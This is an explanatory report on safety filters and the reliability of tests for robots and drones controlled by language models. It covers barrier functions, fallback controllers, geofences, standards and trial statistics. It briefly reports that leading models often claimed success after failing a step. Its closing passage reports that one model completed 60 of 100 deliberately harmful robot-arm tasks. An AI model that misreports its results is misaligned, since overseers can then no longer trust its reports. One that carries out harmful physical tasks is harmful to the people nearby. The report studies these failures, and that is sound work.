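In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected eleven models to simulated drones through a harness called DroneServer. The median time per decision ranged from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds across models. But the models kept time badly. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 flights, and the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and no "wait" command, so they could only let time pass by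 making more requests. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that software below the language model should handle anything with a deadline.

One option is to slow the drone down while the model is working. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (October 2026), a conventional program adjusts a simulated drone's steering 30 to 50 times a second and reduces its speed until the model's answer arrives. If the drone has already flown past the place the answer refers to, it can return to a recorded position.

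### A drone guided by Claude

*I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 5 December 2026) describes a complete control loop on a real drone, a Ryze Tello with a forward-facing camera and a downward-facing height sensor but no obstacle sensors. Claude had to find a picture hanging somewhere in a room and centre it in the camera image.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
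| Image | The harness gets the newest camera image | 0.5 s |
| Depth estimate | A separate program, Depth Anything V2, estimates distances in metres | 0.1 s |
| Model decision | Claude chooses a movement | 5.6 s |
| Collision guard | The harness accepts or refuses the movement | Not listed separately |
| Movement | The drone carries it out | 2 to 3 s |

A full step takes about 9 seconds, and the first three stages account for the 6.2-second delay in the example above. Gorpynich does not name the version of Claude. He published two videos but no success or collision rate, so the experiment shows how such a loop works but not how reliable it is.

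The collision guard refuses any movement that would end within 0.35 m of something it has seen, a distance Gorpynich chose through testing. As he describes it, the rule leaves several gaps:

- **The path between the endpoints.** Suppose a thin pole stands 0.8 m ahead and Claude asks to fly 1.5 m forward. The movement would end 0.7 m beyond the pole, so it satisfies the rule, but the drone would hit the pole on the way.
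- **Unseen objects.** The camera faces forward. If the drone flies sideways or backwards, it may hit something that has never appeared in an image.
- **Moving objects.** By the time Claude has decided, the image is about 6 seconds old, and someone walking at 1 m/s has covered 6 m. Checking a new image just before take-off on each movement would help, but the person could still walk 2 to 3 m before the movement ends.
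- **Depth errors.** Suppose a wall is 2 m away but the program estimates 2.3 m. A movement of 1.9 m would seem to end 0.4 m from the wall, so the guard would allow it. The drone would actually end 0.1 m from the wall, which may be less than the distance from its camera to the tips of its propellers.

Checking the whole path would close the first gap. The other three require better sensors, larger margins, or new measurements while the drone moves.

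### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns such measurements into a speed limit that drops as the machine gets closer to an obstacle. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to cars that must keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and stay in their lane.

The method uses a safety measure *h* that is zero or more as long as the machine is safe. For a drone that must stay 0.35 m from an obstacle, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus 0.35 m. A command filter, the program between the model and the motors, then enforces this condition:

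rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* sets how quickly the drone may use up its margin, *h*. If the obstacle is 1.35 m away, *h* is 1 m. With *α* = 1 per second, *h* may shrink by at most 1 m per second, so the drone may approach at no more than 1 m/s. At a distance of 0.85 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.35 m it is zero. If the drone starts 1.35 m away and always flies at the limit, its margin shrinks to 0.37 m after one second and 0.05 m after three, but never becomes negative.

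The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the model gave:

minimise |*u* − *u*(model)|², subject to the condition on *h*

Here *u* is the velocity the filter sends on. If the drone is 1.35 m from the obstacle and the model commands 2 m/s straight towards it, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s. A command of 0.6 m/s passes unchanged. If the model commands 2 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces only the forward part.

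The method needs frequent measurements, so a harness like Gorpynich's would have to update its distances and the drone's speed several times a second. A simpler alternative is to push machines away from each other when they get too close, as Shibu and colleagues did with their drone formations.

### What the guarantee assumes

The obstacle in the example stands still. If it instead moves towards the drone at 0.5 m/s, the drone may approach at only 0.5 m/s, because both movements reduce *h*. A filter that treats the obstacle as stationary would still allow 1 m/s.

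The example also assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, uses a condition that takes momentum into account:

*h*″ + (*α*₁ + *α*₂)*h*′ + *α*₁*α*₂*h* ≥ 0

Here *h*′ is the rate of change of *h*, and *h*″, the rate of change of *h*′, depends on the drone's acceleration. The filter can therefore start braking before the drone reaches the boundary, but this works only if the drone can brake hard enough. A drone 1 m from the boundary and approaching it at 3 m/s has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. If its limit is 4 m/s², no available command can keep it from crossing the boundary.

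Rahmadiansah proved that the drone stays out of the forbidden zone if it starts in a safe state and the filter can always find a permitted command. His proof also assumes stationary obstacles with known positions and sizes, and accurate measurements of the drone's position and speed. In his November 2026 simulations, the filtered drone came within a millimetre of the zone but did not enter it. Without the filter, it went about 1.4 to 1.6 m into the zone. Because the filter allows the drone to fly up to the boundary, the zone has to include a margin for measurement errors.

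Two studies on real drones had encouraging results under controlled conditions, though no language model controlled either drone. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (October 2026), a drone made three flights among nine obstacles without a collision, while a motion-capture system measured its position 240 times a second. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the filter steered a drone around and over obstacles in a hallway, then made it hover at a dead end. The safety measure sometimes dropped slightly below zero because of changing observations and errors in the motion model, but the drone still kept its required distance.

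A safety proof also applies only to the filter it describes. *Aero-VPA* (November 2026) proves that a filter for a learned drone controller is safe, but states that the version running on the drone differs in four ways and has no such guarantee. For example, when several obstacles are close, correcting the command for one can violate the safety condition for another.

When position data are poor, overriding commands may not help. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (July 2026) compared two ways of keeping small drones apart when satellite positioning was unreliable. Both used the same cautious estimate of the other aircraft's positions. Using it to filter the drones' actions with barrier functions brought no measurable improvement, but giving it to the trained controllers reduced near-collisions by 90%. The controllers had learned to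 resolve conflicts over several steps, and the filter disrupted these manoeuvres because it considered only the next step. A language model may not have learned such manoeuvres, so the result may not apply to one.

### Tests with a language model in the loop

*SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to steer a simulated drone pursuing another drone among obstacles. The model chose a general direction, and a barrier-function check covered a range of directions around it to allow for imprecise flying. The system also retrieved written knowledge about flying and pursuit.

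Adding the check to this system raised the share of pursuits without a safety violation from 45% to 85% and the success rate from 70% to 80%. Every percentage is a multiple of 5, which is consistent with as few as 20 pursuits per setting, so the gain in success could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues describe the check as provably safe, but 15% of the pursuits still included a violation, possibly because the check covers the language model's choice of direction, while a separate trained controller flies the drone if the direction passes. They also conclude that safety does not depend on the model's size, but their results offer limited support for this. With Qwen-max, 85% of pursuits were free of violations, compared with only 65% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

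In a robot-arm test, *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GLM-4.5V to name the object most likely to get in the arm's way. Other software located the object with depth cameras and enclosed it and the gripper in ellipsoids. A barrier-function filter then corrected the commands of the vision-language-action model π0.5 20 times a second. Each correction took less than half a millisecond.

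The researchers ran 1,600 simulated attempts, with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path.

| Movements allowed (%) | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with filter | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7 | 77.9 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
| Position and rotation | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Position and rotation, long tasks only | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |

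Avoiding collisions usually helped the robot complete its task, because a knocked-over obstacle could hide the object it needed. The long tasks were an exception. Hu and colleagues found that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, such as unusually high ones, and π0.5 then behaved erratically.

The guarantee covers only collisions between the gripper and the chosen obstacle, and assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Most of the remaining collisions happened because GLM-4.5V chose the wrong obstacle or because other software misjudged the obstacle's position or size. The filter didn't protect the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things too. The researchers report that the filter, when tested on a real arm, avoided obstacles that π0.5 alone hit, but they give no success or collision rate.

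*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (July 2026) built the safety condition into the process that generates the movements, so it could account for several future movements. On the same benchmark, 82.8% of attempts had no collisions and 81.6% completed the task.

### Switching to a trusted controller

A harness can take control away from the model instead of correcting individual commands. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) recommends this approach because engineers can rarely verify an entire system that contains a large AI model.

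The stopping-distance formula gives the latest point at which the monitor can switch to the trusted controller. Suppose that controller takes over in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². If the drone is flying toward the boundary at 2 m/s, the monitor has to switch at least 0.7 m before the boundary. If engineers have verified the controller only for braking at 2 m/s², that distance increases to 1.2 m, even if the drone can brake harder.

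Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a filter can cause chattering, meaning rapid back-and-forth corrections. Switching to a trusted controller avoids this but restricts the model to states from which that controller is proven to recover. The researchers enlarge this set of states by choosing between several trusted controllers while the robot moves.

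Switching is also meant to let a developer replace the language model without repeating the whole safety analysis, which would be useful when new models arrive every few months. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying these systems violates the conditions this requires.

The right fallback depends on the machine. Stopping is usually safe for an arm, unless it is holding something over a flame or pressing against a person, but a drone has to stay in the air. The *Aero-VPA* drone receives a zero-velocity command if no new decision arrives for 0.3 seconds. At 2 m/s, it would travel 0.6 m before that command.

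### Geofences, force limits and emergency stops

A geofence is a boundary that a drone must not cross. Ramos Silva and Burke tested one by asking models to fly a simulated drone 50 km north. In 110 trials, no drone left the permitted area. On 14 August 2026, they repeated the test with a real drone in a netted cage, and DroneServer rejected a target 30 m outside the fence. The drone held its position and then landed normally.

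DroneServer checks every command against the fence and limits on altitude and speed, which takes about 0.12 milliseconds. It refuses take-offs and new destinations if the drone's position data are missing or out of date, but still accepts commands to land, hold position or return. Wind can still push a drone across the boundary after its target passes the check, so the autopilot also needs to check the drone's actual position against a fence. The researchers don't rely on the autopilot's fence alone, because someone may have switched it off.

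A geofence can also fail if it uses the wrong frame of reference. While writing their software, Ramos Silva and Burke found five cases in which confusing heights measured from sea level, from the take-off point and along a downward axis turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

Limits on a robot arm's speed and force reduce the harm from collisions that the other checks miss. An arm whose moving part acts like a 10 kg mass carries 1.25 joules of energy at 0.5 m/s and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. A force limit can also stop an arm that has reached the right place but pushes too hard, as happened with the models in the button-pressing test. The protective stops that ended some of the real-robot trials work similarly.

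An emergency stop has to work even if the model, the harness and the network all fail. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, a safety pilot could cut a drone's motors by radio without going through the server. They tried this on two real drones, and both fell to the ground. A drone falling from 3 m hits the ground at nearly 8 m/s, so cutting the motors makes sense only when continued flight is more dangerous than the fall. DroneServer therefore lets a model order a landing immediately but requires confirmation before it cuts the motors.

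### Standards for robots and drones

The main international standard for industrial robot installations is ISO 10218-2. In the second edition, published in February, ISO (2025) added most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that work near people. The standard covers emergency and protective stops, speed limits, and two ways to protect people who share a space with a robot:

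- Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it reaches someone. An annex that users of the standard must follow covers the required distance.
- Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below harmful levels. The annex on contact limits is for guidance only.

Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that sensors outside the robot do the monitoring. A simplified calculation shows how far apart the arm and a person must be for the arm to stop in time. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², so it stops after 0.35 seconds. In that time the arm covers about 0.23 m and the person 0.56 m. With another 0.1 m for measurement errors, the required distance is about 0.9 m. If the arm had to wait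 6.2 seconds for a language model before braking, the required distance would be almost 17 m.

The standard requires the complete application, including the tool, the workpieces and the task program, to be validated as safe for collaboration, rather than the robot by itself. This requirement is difficult to apply when a language model chooses new movements for every task. Many machines that language models control are also outside the standard's scope, because ISO (2025) excludes airborne robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public.

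For drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to monitor a complex function that engineers cannot certify by conventional methods. One of its examples is an autopilot based on machine learning. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if necessary, much as in the Simplex architecture. The standard applies to drones of all sizes and is meant to reduce the work of recertifying an aircraft after changes to the complex function, which could include replacing a model. It provides a framework for setting safe boundaries, but the developer still has to work out the distances for a particular drone.

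### Safe movements with the wrong result

Suppose a robot arm has to water a plant next to a laptop, and the model aims for the wrong spot. The gripper moves slowly, stays 20 cm above the laptop and tilts the watering can. It hits nothing, applies no excessive force and stays within its permitted area, so none of the limits above stops it from pouring water on the keyboard.

A filter can prevent this if it has a rule about what the robot is carrying. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a language model determines which objects must not pass over which others, and a barrier function enforces the rule. The robot may carry a dry sponge but not a cup of water over a laptop. It also has to keep the cup upright and move slowly near objects that water could damage. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (October 2026) uses a similar approach on drones.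 Its language model adjusts the required clearance for different kinds of objects, such as people and vehicles, but never commands the drone directly.

These systems catch only the hazards that the language model identifies. If the model wrongly labels the cup as empty, the filter will let the robot carry it over the laptop.

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (May 2026) tested a small real drone flying past obstacles to a worksite. The drone got trapped or crashed both with no filter and with a filter that enforced only the safety rules. It succeeded only when the filter's formula also included the task's goals and the order of its steps. That filter still depends on a correct description of the task. If a user wants only one of two adjacent plants watered, watering the other breaks no rule unless someone has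 specified which plant is meant.

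## What test results show about reliability

Most published success rates for robots controlled by language models come from too few trials to show how often the robot would fail in daily use. They also depend on test conditions that may not hold in a home or workplace, such as surroundings that don't change while the model is computing.

### How much a few trials show

GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects on real robots in 17 of 18 trials, or 94%. Over thousands of trials under the same conditions, the rate might settle well above or below that. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 73% to 99.9%. The lower limit is the success rate *p* at which a robot would get 17 or more successes only 2.5% of the time:

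18*p*¹⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁸ = 0.025

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.727. The same method gives a range of 0 to 28% for Astra's 11 failed attempts at inserting a plug. The two ranges don't overlap, so the tasks almost certainly differ in difficulty, but neither result gives a precise failure rate for the robot.

Ten trials per task is a common number, but it gives only a rough estimate of reliability. According to approximate intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), five successes in ten trials are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and ten successes with a rate from 72% to 100%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task, which reduces the margin of error for success rates near 50% from about 30 percentage points either way to about 10. Telling apart two systems with success rates of 60% and 70% takes more, about 356 trials of each, according to *Physical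 AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

Scoring progress instead of only success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed to compare systems. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail results but 18 with graded scores. However, graded scores show which system gets further, and that may not be the system that finishes more often.

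### Rare failures and long tasks

A system that never fails in a test may still fail later. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of roughly:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. Astra's manipulation trials on the Unitree G1 humanoid took over an hour each, so 3,000 of them would take one robot more than four months, running day and night.

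Small error rates also add up within a task. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and errors are independent, the chance of *n* steps without an error is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate per step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. This error rate can easily go unnoticed because a test of 100 attempts would show about one error, like the server-room answer in the evacuation test.

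A robot can still finish a task after making an error if it notices and repairs the error. If it does this for nine out of ten errors, the unrepaired error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%. However, leading models often claimed success after a failure.

### When one fault affects every trial

The formulas above assume that trials are independent. But a change in lighting can make the same object hard to recognise in every trial, and a map error can send a drone towards the same wall on every flight. A thousand flights without a failure using one correct map provide little evidence of how the drone would perform with an incorrect map.

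Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that a trained robot in their laboratory folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, the robot failed in all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If each attempt still had a 65% chance of success, all eight would fail in only about one of every 4,400 sets of eight attempts, so some change in the surroundings probably caused the failures.

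A standard formula shows how much information such related trials lose. If a test has *n* trials, with *m* in each room, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same room, the trials are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If results from the same room have a correlation of 0.2, then 1,000 trials split evenly across ten rooms give a buyer about as much information about an average room as 48 independent trials. Testing in more rooms would help more than repeating the test in the same ten. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however many times the robot handled each one.

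### How test conditions change scores

Some conditions raise a score without any change to the model. The table gathers examples for GPT-6 Astra from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

| Condition | Result without it | Result with it | When a user can count on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the normal steps (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 81.9% | When failed attempts do no harm |
| Demonstrations (SIMPLE) | 70.8% | 90.8% | When someone has recorded the task |
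| Grasp scripts written by a person (robot hands) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | When an expert has prepared them |
| A camera that can see the vase's opening (flower task) | Failed | Succeeded | When the robot can move a camera there |
| Partial credit (LIBERO-Ultra-Long, original order of steps) | 63.3% | 90.1% | When a half-finished task is useful |

The two figures in the last row come from the same 30 attempts. Astra completed the whole chain of steps in 63.3% of them, and on average got 90.1% of the way through before its first uncorrected mistake. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid control, also reports complete successes separately from partial progress.

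Demonstrations do not always help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that another study found a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, while other researchers reported gains.

Allowing retries can also raise the success rate considerably. A robot that succeeds in 60% of first attempts would succeed within three attempts 94% of the time, if each attempt had the same chance and failures did no damage. The first-attempt rate is the relevant one for tasks like carrying a full glass, where trying again doesn't undo a spill.

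### Paused and running worlds

Most simulators pause while the model works out its next command. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) measured the difference this makes by having eight models steer a simulated robot along 36 city routes among pedestrians and vehicles. The table compares runs in the densest traffic.

| Average for eight models | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
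| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions per run while the robot was acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

The success rate barely changed, but collisions became twelve times as common. Most of them happened while the robot waited for its next command. Real pedestrians would probably step around a waiting robot more often than those in the test, so the count may overstate the danger. The robot also had no separate fast controller to move it out of the way. The instructions for the two modes differed slightly.

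Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused world, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in the running one. More reasoning raised the average from 40.7 to 62.0 collisions per run. The robot hit slightly fewer things while acting but spent much longer standing in traffic. At a higher reasoning setting, Fable's response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, while its progress per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 m.

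*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in video games. GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of six games when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

Simulators can account for a model's thinking time in several ways. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) measures how long the model takes and advances the simulation by that amount, so at 30 frames a second, an 8-second decision moves it forward 240 frames. This reflects what a user would experience, but the score depends on the speed of the provider's computers. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) instead advances the simulation by a fixed amount of time per token, which is the same for every model. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it ignores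 the real advantage of a model that runs on faster hardware.

### The October 2026 proposal

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes a household test in which events continue while the model thinks. The robot keeps following its previous command, food keeps cooking and water keeps running. The proposal also has people state tasks as needs, such as "make breakfast", and gives the robot no demonstrations from the home or of the task. The robot can learn by exploring, but exploring takes time.

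Existing tests often check only whether a condition holds at one moment. In a bacon-cooking task from the BEHAVIOR benchmark, burned bacon still counts as cooked, and the goal doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove. A proposed judge would monitor the whole run and continue after the robot reports that it has finished. In one example, the robot must close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it and turn off an empty burner within two minutes.

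The judge would also score a result by its usefulness and timing. In the breakfast example, toast is worth 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1. A breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes, then loses value steadily, reaching zero at 30 minutes. If the judge multiplies usefulness by timing, egg and toast after 14 minutes scores 0.8. The full breakfast after 20 minutes scores 0.67, so a model could lose points by spending too long planning how to include coffee.

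The prototype flat described earlier is only a first step, and the researchers list several obstacles to a full test. The simulator has to model heat, liquids and contact well enough for the judge to rely on it, since a badly modelled hinge can look like a mistake by the robot. Long runs are also expensive to repeat, so a more realistic test may produce fewer trials and wider confidence intervals. It would therefore complement large numbers of short tests rather than replace them.

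### Does success show physical reasoning?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, a paper from June, argue that task success cannot show whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) reasons about physics. They divide the model's job into working out what the instruction and scene mean, and choosing an action that suits physical properties such as mass and friction. In their view, researchers who credit a VLA's success to its language and image training assume that the meaning is enough:

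P(action | meaning, physical properties) ≈ P(action | meaning)

A robot gets the same score whether it lifts a cup by adjusting to the cup's weight or because the test resembles its training and the usual movement happens to work. Recording the stage at which a robot fails doesn't identify the cause, because a failed grasp could come from misunderstanding the task or from misjudging the friction. Success with objects that weren't in the robot's demonstrations is also hard to interpret, because those objects may have appeared in the web images used in its earlier training.

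This part of the argument is sound, but Chen and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that training on still images and text cannot in principle supply the physical information. Text does contain some of it, for example that a full kettle is heavier than an empty one. VLAs also train on robot demonstrations, which show the effects of actions. In one of the paper's main examples, a VLA did almost perfectly on tabletop tasks but failed often when extra objects were present, even though it still found its target. The failures show that the model was fragile, but they don't test physical reasoning separately, because the extra objects changed the picture without changing the target's weight or friction.

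For a robot that puts the same cups on the same shelf every day, thousands of successful trials are better evidence of reliability than any explanation of how it works. How it works matters more when conditions change. A robot that has memorised one grip may fail with the first wet cup, and trials with dry cups would not reveal this.

Chen and colleagues propose controlled variation, which means keeping the instruction and type of object the same while changing a physical property that calls for a different action. They also suggest instructions such as "pick up the heavier cup", for cups that look alike. Unless someone tells the robot which cup is heavier, it has to find out by touching or lifting them. The test then records two results:

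success rate = P(right cup) × P(handled correctly | right cup)

A robot's overall success rate doesn't show whether it fails more often at understanding instructions or at handling objects. A robot that chooses the right cup 90% of the time and handles it correctly in 80% of those trials has a success rate of 72%. A robot that chooses the right cup 80% of the time and handles it correctly in 90% of those trials has the same success rate, but its main weakness is understanding the instruction.

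Such a test can show whether the robot's actions change appropriately with weight or friction, and over what range. It would have to include both heavy and fragile cups, since a robot that always squeezes hard could pass a test that used only heavy ones. Maurya and colleagues' balancing test came close to this design. Shifting the object's centre of mass caused a sharp drop in π0.5's success rate, which is strong evidence that the model had not learned to adjust. A robot that passed might still use a simple learned rule instead of anything people would call reasoning, but that rule would be good enough for the user within the range tested.

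### What a useful report contains

A useful report gives the model version, harness, robot, date, number of trials, and a definition of success written before the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them considered this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the person judging the trials not know which system is running, and that competing systems take turns in the same session.

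The entries below are invented, for a robot that made 200 attempts to put a cup on a shelf.

| Entry | Example | What the 84.5% success rate hides |
|---|---|---|
| Results by condition | 98 of 100 in daylight, 71 of 100 under lamps | The robot is much less reliable in the evening |
| Collisions and severity | Six contacts, the hardest at 40 newtons, and one broken cup | Some failures cost more than others |
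| Near misses | A gap of less than 5 cm in 23 attempts | Some successes were close to being collisions |
| Interventions | An operator stopped the arm four times | A person prevented some of the harm |
| Filter refusals | 61 blocked commands, nine of them harmless | The model relied on the filter |
| Response time | Median 6 seconds, longest 31 seconds | The robot may be too slow near moving people |

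Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than collisions, so a short test is more likely to reveal them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest measuring how close a robot comes to breaking a rule. If the rule is to stay 0.5 m from people and the smallest gaps in three runs are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.52 m, the margins are 40, 20 and 2 cm. All three runs count as safe, but the last one deserves attention because it nearly broke the rule.

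Descriptions of failures can show how systems with nearly identical scores differ. In one test by the same researchers, two trained robots had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14. The first usually failed because it missed or dropped the bar, so it needs a better grasp. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray, which a better grasp would not fix.

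Reports should separate a model's refusals from its failed attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites a test called RoboHarm, in which Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful robot-arm trials and refused only two. In the other 38, it neither refused nor completed the task, and a more capable model might have succeeded.
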